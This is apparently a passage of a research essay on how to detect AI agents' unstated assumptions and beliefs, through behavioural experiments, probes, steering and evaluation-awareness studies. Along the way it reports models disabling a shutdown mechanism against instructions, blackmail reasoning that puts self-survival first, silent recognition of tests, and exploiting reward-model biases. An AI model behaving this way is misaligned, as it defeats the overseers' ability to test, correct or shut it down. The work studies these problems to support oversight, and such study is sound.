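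Most of the effects in hiring were about as small. Where models favoured one gender without saying so, they favoured women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The unstated effects of race were similar in size and favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. Other models cited most of the details that one model left unmentioned, so the problem varies a great deal between models. The statistical evidence is also uneven, since a third of the effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

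The test files around the customer database could have influenced the model in the same way as the sentence about religion. Arcuschin and colleagues show that such influences occur even when nobody plants an answer. They also show that a language model can suggest possible influences to test, so researchers don't have to think of each one themselves. Any influence it doesn't suggest would remain untested.

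### Whether a hidden bias is a belief

Many people report egalitarian attitudes, but on indirect tests of social bias they associate some groups more quickly than others with good or bad qualities. Developers train language models to avoid openly prejudiced statements, and Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues asked whether models that pass direct tests still make similar associations.

In a study published in 2025, Bai and colleagues used a word association test that gives a model a pair of names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words to match with them, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most current models that passed explicit tests of bias still produced stereotyped associations, according to *Could you be wrong* (2025). An early version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), also looked for bias in the models' decisions. *Explicit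 vs. Implicit* (2025) also found little stereotyping on direct tests and much more on indirect ones in every model it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models texts in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, but associated Black people with more positive qualities when the prompt named them. An evaluator who asked only about Black people would have missed the association with less prestigious jobs.

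These tests show that direct questions can miss something systematic, but it may not be a belief. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that associations can come from patterns in language. Much simpler programs that represent each word by the words that appear near it show associations like those found in people. Such a program can connect "Sara" with "kitchen" because the words often appear in similar texts. This association is not a belief, because it makes no claim about Sara that could be true or false.

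The association would be closer to a belief if it led a model to treat Sara as less qualified in many different decisions. But in the hiring experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, the effects that models did not mention favoured women and Black applicants, whereas word association tests reveal the usual stereotypes. The studies used different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that we cannot predict a model's decisions from its word associations.

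Even a consistent effect on decisions might come from a preference rather than a belief. A model may favour women in hiring because it estimates that they will do the job slightly better, or because it gives some weight to hiring more women when applicants are equally good. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model to predict each applicant's performance as well as choose whom to interview. If changing an applicant's name altered both the predictions and the decisions, an unstated belief about ability would be a reasonable explanation, but a preference would fit better if only the decisions changed.

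In the logic of general awareness, such a belief would also differ from the database agent's. The agent had ruled out every situation in which the database was not a copy. A model that is 3 percentage points more likely to interview women still rejects many of them, and clearly has not ruled out that a man might do the job better. Its belief, if it has one, would be a slight difference in probability.

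### What the question itself changes

Even if a model could fully report its internal state, a question might change that state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why this is hard to avoid. A language model's state depends on all the tokens it has processed. A question adds tokens, so the model answers from a state that did not exist before the question.

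Guessing games show how this can mislead researchers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) has a model secretly select a target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and treats the model as having an internal belief state about the target throughout the game. Shkolnikov tested whether Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B make such a secret choice at all. The models saw ten numbered options and were told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE".

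When Shkolnikov later asked the models which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Every run had exactly the same text up to that question, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have secretly chosen different options in different runs. The models made a choice when asked for one and reported it as if they had made it earlier.

By contrast, when the context already stated the secret choice, such as option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability when asked. In another version that asked for the option's content instead of its number, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. Questions can therefore reveal information that was already there, even though they change the model's state.

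This limits premise 3. If the database agent had read that the database was live and still had the note in its context, it would probably have mentioned this when asked. If nothing in its context showed whether the database was live, the reply "I thought it was a test copy" might be an explanation it constructed after seeing what it had done. Shkolnikov also found that models explain choices they had no prior reason to make, and fit the explanation to whatever option came up.

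The premise is better supported when it concerns awareness, as Anthropic's experiment on line lengths showed. "Could you be wrong" gives another example, from research on bias. ChatGPT produced stereotyped associations, then immediately pointed out the bias when asked whether it could be wrong. Someone who read only the second answer would have thought ChatGPT was aware of the bias from the start.

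Economists have a similar difficulty with people, because stating a belief can change a person's later choices. Yamin and colleagues avoided this by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, which is easy to do with a language model.

If an evaluator questioned the database agent in a separate conversation, they would be questioning an instance with a different context. Asking in the middle of the task would reach the right instance, but might prevent the deletion the evaluator was trying to predict. If the evaluator also ran the task without the question, the change in behaviour could itself be evidence.

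## Testing for assumptions through behaviour

On de Jager's account, an agent should drop an assumption when the alternative is merely mentioned, but change a considered belief only when given evidence. An agent that doesn't care about live data should respond to neither the mention nor the evidence. These differences suggest a test with three conditions.

| Agent | Nothing said | Live data mentioned | Told the data are live |
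|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the database is a copy | Deletes | Checks first | Leaves the records alone |
| Has considered the question and is confident that it is a copy | Deletes | Deletes | Leaves the records alone |
| Does not care whether the data are live | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |

The first row is too simple, because an agent can think of a possibility without taking it seriously. De Jager gives the example of Olga, an ornithologist who sees a pale bird in the distance and thinks only of ducks, herons and ravens. If someone mentions geese, she accepts that the bird might be one, but if someone mentions crows, she rules them out at once because crows are black. She had overlooked both birds, but only the mention of geese changes what she considers possible.

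The database agent might respond to a mention of live data as Olga does to a mention of crows, immediately deciding that nobody would keep a live database in a test folder. If a mention changes what an agent does, that is therefore evidence that the agent was making an assumption, but it may have been making one even if its behaviour stays the same.

### An invented experiment

A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, so researchers would need to compare how often an agent deletes in each condition. Suppose they run the deletion task 200 times per condition in a sandbox. The database is live each time, and the agent could check this with a single command. The results in this table are invented.

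| Condition | What the agent reads besides the instruction | Runs in which it deletes without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 160 (80%) |
| Irrelevant mention | Some databases contain entries in several languages | 152 (76%) |
| Mention of live data | Some databases are live | 60 (30%) |
| Evidence | This database is live | 8 (4%) |

The fairest comparison is between the two mentions, since both add a sentence to the context. The difference is 76 − 30 = 46 percentage points. Its standard error is

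√(0.76 × 0.24 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, from 37 to 55. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The irrelevant mention lowered the rate by only 4 points, with an interval of about 8 points either way, so it may have had no effect.

If the added sentences only ever prevent deletions, we can divide the runs into four groups. In 4%, the agent would delete even when told that the data are live, perhaps because it doesn't care or because it wrote the wrong command. In 26%, it would stop only when given evidence, so it could have held a considered belief or an assumption that survived the mention. In 46%, the mention would be enough to stop it, as we would expect if it had been making an assumption. In the remaining 24%, it would not delete without checking even after an irrelevant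 mention.

In any sandbox, an agent might delete a "live" database because it thinks nothing there is real, in which case it hasn't made a mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. The last condition is evidence against this explanation, because an agent that thought nothing was real should also delete when told that the data are live, and the agent tested here almost never did.

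The interval reflects only chance variation between runs of one task. More runs of that task would not show whether the agent responds differently to other databases. To draw a more general conclusion, researchers could use 20 different databases, with ten runs of each per condition, and calculate the interval from how much the effect varies between databases.

### When a mention is also a hint

Even a large and reliable effect might not come from an assumption. The sceptic's objection that questions usually carry information also applies to mentions. The agent could take "some databases are live" as evidence about this database or as a polite instruction to check. Either interpretation could produce the 46-point difference even if the agent had already considered that the data might be live.

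*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, despite instructions not to. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, but the models stopped doing it once the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The clarification settled which instruction to follow, but someone who knew only that an extra sentence had changed their behaviour could easily have wrongly concluded that it raised a possibility the models had overlooked.

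In the invented experiment, the irrelevant remark about languages controls for the effect of adding text, but not for the effect of a warning. Researchers should also test a warning that is as alarming as the mention of live data but unrelated to whether the data are live, such as one about a power cut during the deletion. If the agent becomes just as reluctant to delete, the mention of live data probably made it more cautious in general.

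Researchers can make a mention less like an instruction by putting it in a document or a tool's output. For example, the agent might have to read a server manual whose glossary defines "live database". The manual should be the same in every condition except for that entry, so that the manual's presence isn't a clue. But the agent may not connect the entry with its task, in which case the lack of an effect would be uninformative.

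Researchers could tell the agent that a program picked the possibility at random from a long list, so that mentioning it doesn't serve as evidence. But this explanation is odd enough that the agent might suspect a test.

The most informative control is to mention a possibility that the agent has already ruled out, as when someone asks Walt about the pocket he has searched. In these runs the database is a copy, and the agent reads a reliable record of this early in the task. When the possibility of live data is mentioned later, the agent should keep deleting. If it stops as often as in the main experiment, it is probably treating the mention as an instruction.

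Suppose, again with invented figures, that with this record the agent deletes without a further check in 78% of runs after the irrelevant mention and 68% after the mention of live data. The 10-point drop would estimate how much the mention works as an instruction. Subtracting it from 46 leaves 36 points, with a wider interval of about 12 points either way because the calculation uses four rates.

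This subtraction might still leave too large an effect. If the agent treats the mention as weak evidence, it should give the mention little weight when a reliable record is available and more when there is none. The control therefore handles mentions that work as instructions better than mentions that work as evidence. To handle mentions that work as evidence, researchers would need random selection or something similar.

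### Paired environments, cheap checks and resampling

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares bare mentions with evidence in this way on AI agents. Researchers have used several related designs, though mostly to answer other questions.

| Design | What researchers compare | How far they have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare mention with controls | What the agent does after different mentions | Only a proposal |
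| Paired environments | What the agent does in two settings that differ in one respect | On agents, to find out their motives |
| Cheap checks | Whether the agent looks before acting | On agents, by reviewing failed runs |
| Resampling | Many continuations from one point in the reasoning | On models in simulated agent scenarios, to find out what drives a decision |
| Automated search | The effects of many possible influences | Mostly on single answers and decisions |

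For the database agent, one useful pair of environments would differ only in whether the database is live. The agent would see no difference unless it ran the command that reveals it. An agent that checks would spare the live database and delete from the copy, while an agent that doesn't check would treat them alike. This test shows whether the agent's actions depend on the database being live, but not whether an agent that ignores this overlooked it or didn't care.

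A different pair could keep the database the same but place it among the company's sales records instead of test files. If the agent takes more care when the sales records are there, it must be using the folder to judge what kind of database it has found. Researchers could combine the pair with a mention to find out whether the agent considers that judgment or takes it for granted.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?*, ran experiments of this kind on agents. In one, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. The model added its concerns to the email in 65% of these runs, and in none of the runs where the review contained only mundane material.

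To find out why the model disclosed the problem, Aditya and Gerson removed possible reasons from the files and instructions. Removing the ethical content lowered the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, and removing several reasons together lowered it to about 3%. The rate also varied with the recipient. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, but in only 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. Of the many reasons the model gave for its actions, the one it cited most often was not the one with the largest effect.

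Some influences became visible only after Aditya and Gerson had removed stronger ones. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by default, but it lowered the rate once they had removed several other reasons. The same could happen with an assumption that has more than one source. If the folder's name and the surrounding test files each suggest a copy, removing only one could leave the deletion rate unchanged. A researcher who removed them one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

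Aditya and Gerson also warn that it is hard to know what an edit changes. Taking the test files out of the folder removes a clue about the database, but it also makes the folder look tidier, which may make an agent less inclined to clear it out. *Model Incrimination* offers six environments in which agents do something worrying, as practice in distinguishing malign intent from confusion. An environment for studying assumptions would need two more conditions, one with evidence and one with only a mention.

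An agent's failure to make a simple check is easier to observe than the reason for it. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on household chores described in text and 30 on tasks involving everyday apps. In 8 of the household failures and 11 of the app failures, the agent had acted without first getting the information it needed. For example, agents found a relevant note but guessed its format and wrote a program to process it without opening it. They also stopped looking for functions once they had found some that seemed to do the job.

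These are plausible examples of assumptions, but an agent could also have considered opening the note and decided not to bother. The samples are also small and include only failures, so they leave out guesses that were right.

Varying the penalty for checking could help separate these explanations without mentioning to the agent that the data might be live. In the earlier calculation, deleting live data carried a penalty of 1,000, so an agent that gives live data a probability of 0.05% should check whenever the penalty for checking is below 0.5. An agent that never considers live data would not check even at a penalty of 0.01. If an agent still didn't check when the penalty was almost zero, that would be evidence against a considered estimate of 0.05%, but the agent might have assigned a probability of exactly zero or might not care whether the data is live. The check would have to be part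 of a general command, such as one that lists a database's recent users, because naming a tool "check whether live" would reveal the possibility.

Researchers can study a decision at a particular moment by resampling, which means returning to one point in the model's reasoning and generating the rest many times. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Branches* to study simulated scenarios where a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, while sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

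Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns, when inserted into a model's reasoning, usually had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the models produced themselves during resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. If writing "this database could be live" into the database agent's reasoning just before the delete command had no effect, that would therefore be only weak evidence against an assumption.

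Researchers could instead generate, say, 500 continuations from just before the delete command and look for those in which the agent brings up live data without prompting. Suppose it does so in ten and checks the database in nine of those, but deletes at once in most of the other 490. This would suggest that the agent rarely considers live data and usually acts differently when it does. However, the agent might be more cautious in other ways in those ten continuations, which could explain the checks, and it can consider something without writing about it. For a real agent, researchers would also need to restore the files and the harness's memory to their earlier state before each continuation.

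Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how the influence of an unmentioned hint can build up as a model reasons. They gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint, and for each question they chose reasoning that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of that reasoning into the same question without the hint and let the model finish it 100 times. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

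A similar experiment, so far only proposed, could insert the database agent's reasoning into a task where the folder gives no clue that the database is a copy. If the agent still deleted the database, the earlier reasoning would already be steering it towards deletion, even though the agent never stated the assumption. Researchers could vary how much of the reasoning they insert to find out when this begins.

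### Finding assumptions to test

All these tests require someone to think of the assumption first, and agents make far too many assumptions to test them all. Testers need to choose assumptions that are reasonably likely to be false and that, if false, would make the agent's action a mistake.

Past failures are one source of ideas about which assumptions to test for. The failures that *ACCORD* describes suggest testing whether agents take a file's format for granted, for example by giving them files in an unexpected format. But tests based on past failures find only assumptions that have already caused problems, or very similar ones.

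Testers can also ask a model how a proposed action might go wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a method for this called BlackSwan. Before every action that would change the agent's surroundings, the method raises specific hypotheses about how the action could be wrong and tests them. If a test refutes the action, the agent has to propose a different one. The method looks for refutations because a wrong action can pass every check designed to confirm it. For instance, the database agent's command would pass a check that it selected only entries more than seven years old.

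BlackSwan is meant to prevent mistakes. Using it during a task would raise possibilities for the agent, so a tester couldn't tell whether the agent would have considered them on its own. A tester could instead give the record of a finished run to a separate model, ask how each command could have been wrong, and use the answers as mentions in new runs.

The agent can also suggest candidate assumptions itself. In some versions of an experiment in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents write programs to play games or handle tasks in everyday apps, and must list the assumptions each program relies on, each with a check that runs at every step. The agents are told that an assumption is uninformative if nothing ever contradicts it, even when the game changes. A database agent given a similar instruction might write "nobody uses the databases in this folder" and add a check for recent connections.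 But it could list only assumptions that the instruction brought to mind, so it might omit those it was least likely to notice.

Automated searches go further because they test whether each suggested detail affects what the model does. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for details that influence models' decisions on job, loan and university applications, using suggestions from a model that saw only the applications, not the decisions. The search found influences that earlier manual work on the hiring data had not covered. For example, one model preferred Spanish speakers although the job description didn't mention languages. Each test compared two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in the suggested detail, and a filter removed 42% of the suggestions because the versions would have differed in other ways too.

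Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain applicants. In 40 cases the model was also told to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the search detected 34 of these hidden biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified them as mentioned. The 85% success rate therefore shows how well the method tests a proposed bias, not how often it fails to propose one. When they repeated the loan search five times on another model, it found a gender bias every time but a preference for proficient English speakers only four times, so a single search can miss a bias.

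*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from behaviour instead of a list of candidate assumptions. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts. Another language model looks for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge reviews the explanation. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars, and cheaper models can do it for less than a tenth of that.

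In one case, CHIVE found that Gemma 3 27B misunderstood a short function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first parameter, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30.

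The model seems to have assumed that "max" and "min" described the function's limits. Few published examples come closer to finding an assumption that researchers had not already thought of. Renaming the parameters removed the misleading clue, so the result doesn't show whether the model had considered that the names might mislead. Researchers could test this by keeping the names and telling the model that parameter names are sometimes wrong.

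Another of CHIVE's findings shows why a model's silence about a problem can be misleading. A model invented a file name for a tool call and did not mention that the file was missing. The system prompt had told it to respond with "NO other text", and when CHIVE removed that rule, the model reported the missing file. The model could evidently notice the problem, but the rule had discouraged it from saying so.

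In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues caution that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the supposed cause. Coverage is also limited, because the prompts came mostly from ordinary conversations, with about 9% from agents' tasks. The system also investigates only what looks unexpected to the model reading the responses. If an agent deleted old entries from a database in a test folder, this would look normal unless that model had evidence that the database was live. If the model shared the agent's expectations about test folders, it would probably also overlook the possibility that the database was live.

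Testers could estimate how many assumptions they have missed by running two searches and comparing the results. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population, based on how many of the animals caught on one day are caught again on another. Suppose one search finds 20 assumptions and another finds 15, with 10 in common. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. Two searches that use similar language models are unlikely to be independent, and if they tend to overlook the same assumptions, the true number remaining will be higher.

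## Testing for assumptions inside the network

A behavioural test can show that an agent spares live records once someone mentions them, but not what the agent was representing a moment earlier, when it was about to delete them. Researchers can look for this in the activations without asking the agent anything, though they then have to work out what a pattern of activations represents and whether it affects the agent's behaviour.

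### Training and reading a probe

Researchers train a probe on examples of the difference they want it to detect. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, wanted to know whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of short prompts from a 2025 study by Tim Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair presented the conversation as one with a real user, and the other as one with an AI evaluator. They ran the prompts through a model, recorded the activations at the last token, and computed for each layer

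*v* = average of [*a*(user prompt) − *a*(evaluator prompt)]

Here *a* is the list of activations, and the average covers the 16 pairs. Scaling *v* to length 1 gives a direction, *d*. A new prompt's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in *d*. The higher the score, the more the activations resemble those for a real user.

Suppose a layer had two activations instead of thousands. If they averaged (4, 3) for user prompts and (1, −1) for evaluator prompts, *v* would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so *d* would be (0.6, 0.8). The average user prompt would score 4.8 and the average evaluator prompt −0.2. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) would score 2.0, slightly closer to the evaluator average.

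Heidari and colleagues tested their probes on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of models' honesty. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen test question. Guessing gives 0.5. The best layer scored above 0.7 in all six open-weight models, but some layers scored below 0.5, so the result depends on which layer is probed.

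Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style, and a probe might respond only to that. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that much of models' apparent ability to recognise tests came from prompt format. When the researchers swapped the formats, the best AUROC for the models' own judgments was 0.622, and even a neutral rewrite of one set of questions broke the performance of 13 of 36 models. A probe trained on the original format still scored at least 0.98. The activations therefore still distinguished tests from ordinary messages after the models' answers had stopped doing so, and an evaluator relying on those answers would have missed this.

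### Steering

Steering tests whether a representation affects what a model does. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations, or subtract one, while the model runs. In the two-number example, subtracting *d* once from (2, 1) gives (1.4, 0.2), and the score falls from 2.0 to 1.0. If the model then behaves more like it does in a test, the direction has some influence on its behaviour. Researchers repeat the experiment with random directions, because any large disturbance can change what a model writes.

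When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards the evaluator side, the models talked more about being tested. Another language model rated this talk from 0 to 3, and the average rating rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. But adding the idea of a test may simply make a model talk about tests, as mentioning one would. Removing a representation the model already has is more informative, because it shows what the model does without it.

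Researchers can sometimes read a signal accurately from a model's activations without being able to use it to control the model's output. Zhang and colleagues recovered Qwen3-4B's preference for "yes" or "no" from its activations, with correlations of about 0.93 to 0.96 when they trained and tested on the same kind of prompt. Steering changed the preference at that point in the text but did not reliably change the answer the model went on to write. The readout was also less accurate on kinds of prompt not used in training. A probe for live databases might likewise work in one company's folders and fail in another's.

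### The search for a truth direction

These probes need labelled examples. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a model's truth judgments without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and trained a probe to give each statement a probability. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, write the quantity that training minimises for each pair as

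(*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no)))² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second penalises a probe that gives both answers 50%. If the probe gives "Cats are mammals. Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Cats are mammals. No" 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the total is 0.25. The method also removes the average difference between statements ending in "Yes" and those ending in "No", so the probe cannot succeed by detecting the last word.

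Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A probe that gave every true answer 0 and every false answer 1 would minimise it, and so would a probe that detected which answer most people would give. Herrmann and Levinstein made this objection in earlier work, where they also reported that probes did badly on negated sentences. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the method assumes that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is what the model knows, though it could equally be something else.

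Researchers have made more progress on negation than on this objection. Sadiekh and colleagues cite work showing that networks represent truth separately from whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, which helps explain why a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones. They also extended Burns's method to pairs of opposite statements in 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which made the results worse in models that had separated the statements well. This suggests that their probes had responded to the meaning of "not". But each pair contained a harmful claim and a harmless one, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting which claims are socially acceptable.

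Mendozza and Søgaard found that steering along truth directions changes what models do. This is better evidence of belief because it shows that the models use the information, but it doesn't show which of several closely related properties the directions represent.

### Recognising a test without saying so

The belief that researchers have studied most in this way is that the model is being tested. It matters to developers because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass evaluations and then cause harm in use. Anthropic calls this recognition "unverbalized" when the model's activations suggest it thinks it is being evaluated but it doesn't say so in its reasoning or answer.

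Models sometimes say that they think they are being tested. Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (a report that accompanies a new model) left out the full results of three families of tests. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company explains that the model often mentioned being tested and probably recognised the tests even when it didn't mention them. Such remarks are very rare in other evaluations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few and treats the count as a lower bound.

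Anthropic looked for unstated recognition in Claude Mythos Preview using a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how the tool works. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for matching the originals closely. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

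This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the tool sometimes invents details. Given a text about a royal dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens.

| What researchers examined | Signs in the activations | Signs in the text |
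|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models answering MASK questions (Heidari and colleagues) | A probe separates tests from real conversations, with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer | Clear in at most 0.2% of outputs, weak or ambiguous in up to 6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview in simulated audits (Anthropic) | 7.6% of turns showed recognition in the activations, the text or both | Absent in most of those turns |
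| Claude Mythos Preview in coding work at Anthropic | 7 of about 2,700 turns | None |

The 7.6% comes from transcripts in which nobody had told the model about evaluation or monitoring. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Unstated recognition of a test has more chances to occur in a longer conversation, and about 29% of conversations contained some.

In one of these conversations, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a fictional illegal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it treated nuclear proliferation as a real danger. But the tool described the activations as "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

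There is no independent record of what the model believed, so nobody can check such a reading directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings varied as expected. The tool reported that the model recognized a test more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. A blog post about this work, *Claude knows when you're testing it* by jeibros, puts the rates at below 1% for real users and between 16% and 26% for safety tests.

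These comparisons make it likely that the tool detects something about tests, but they are less convincing about individual cases. Anthropic also built a probe for test recognition in Mythos Preview, and its readings were noisy and only weakly related to the tool's descriptions. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe's scores with what models wrote in response to each prompt. The correlation was never above 0.19, and in most of the models it was no better than for a random direction. We cannot tell from this whether models usually don't mention it when they recognize a test or whether the probe responds to something else.

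### What happens when researchers suppress the representation

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, removing its representation of a test should make its behaviour worse. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's February 2026 system card. The researchers recorded the model's activations for pairs of descriptions, such as one of an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" and one of an assistant having a conversation. They then subtracted the difference from its activations while it worked. They kept this steering weak because stronger steering produced garbled text. For comparison, they also steered with differences from unrelated pairs, such as trains arriving and leaving.

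| Model | Result of steering away from "this is a test" |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More misaligned responses in some cases |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | More cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero |
| Early version of Claude Mythos Preview | More cooperation with misuse, with small increases in deception |
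| An open model with 8 billion parameters | Less compliance with harmful requests |

*Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises the Sonnet 4.5 result and adds that the model recognised tests more in the later stages of its training. For Opus 4.6, only one of the four directions had much effect. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 normally does.

The last row comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Steering that model towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of attacks on its safety training by about 7.5 percentage points, and steering it towards "evaluation" raised the rate by about the same amount. Steering in random directions had no effect. One experiment on 200 prompts is limited evidence, but it shows that recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, which goes against the usual worry.

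Anthropic suggests two interpretations of its result. Opus 4.6 might help with misuse more readily in real use than in evaluations. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test might be one way the model detects misuse, including by real users. If so, the steering removed a useful precaution, and its effect reveals little about how the model normally behaves.

The near-zero rates of blackmail offer limited reassurance, because steering did not remove recognition entirely and the model may have behaved well because it still recognised the test. Anthropic used another tool, which describes activations in words, to examine Opus 4.6 at 50 random tokens in each transcript of the blackmail test. The steered model almost never mentioned being tested, but the tool's descriptions still indicated recognition in a fairly high share of transcripts.

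That measure could also overstate recognition, since one positive reading among the 50 tokens was enough to flag a transcript. If the tool had a 2% false-positive rate per token and its errors were independent, it would flag about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model had recognised nothing.

### Whether the model assumes that it is in a test

"This is a test" would be an assumption only if the model never considered that the situation might be real. Anthropic's examples look more like judgments that the model has considered but not stated. If the model could put these judgments into words, they would still be explicit beliefs in the logician's sense.

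The descriptions cannot settle this, because the tool may put into words activations that the model itself cannot. Gurnee and colleagues studied how a model used line lengths to guide its writing, though the lengths were not in a form it could report. A tool trained to rebuild activations might describe that kind of information too. Some descriptions could also be labels for a type of text, such as "red-teaming/jailbreak transcript", which the tool produced in a conversation about consciousness. A reader could classify a conversation that way without forming any view about their own situation.

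In scenarios where they find unstated recognition, researchers could also add a sentence merely mentioning that some conversations like this one involve real users, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They would need the same controls as for the database agent.

The opposite belief, that the work is real, is a better candidate for an assumption. In almost all of the 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work, Mythos Preview acted as if the work was real, and neither its text nor its activations showed any sign that it had considered whether it was being tested. This belief was also correct, as de Jager would expect of most assumptions. But the evidence for calling it an assumption is that the researchers found no such sign, and their tools could have found none for other reasons.

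### Beliefs that researchers put there

Researchers can better judge a tool for detecting a model's beliefs when they have trained those beliefs into the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model designed to write the section sign, §, whenever it recognises a test, and never to mention the test in words. The sign has no prior connection with tests, so a reader would not understand it, but researchers can count its appearances and compare them with measurements of the model's activations. The comparison would show how well a tool finds unstated judgments. Researchers would learn less about assumptions from it, because this model has to distinguish tests from real use to write the sign.

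In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a language model by training it on many documents, such as articles and reports, that another model had written as if the claims were true. They then tested for three signs of real belief: whether the model used a claim when answering questions several steps removed from it, whether it held on to the claim when challenged, and whether probes classified the claim as they did true ones. Claims implanted through documents often passed these tests, whereas claims stated in a prompt or edited directly into the network did not. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were easier to dislodge, and the probes could distinguish them from things the model knew.

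The second sign is relevant to assumptions because they should be easier to dislodge than ordinary beliefs. However, a challenge usually contains an argument or evidence, so it is a harsher test than a mention alone.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. They first used invented documents to teach the model that the systems which score models' answers during training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also exploited others it had only read about, so its behaviour depended on what it believed about the scoring. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the objective, by analysing activations, testing behaviour or searching the training data. The fourth, which could send the model messages but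 had no access to its activations or training data, did not find it.

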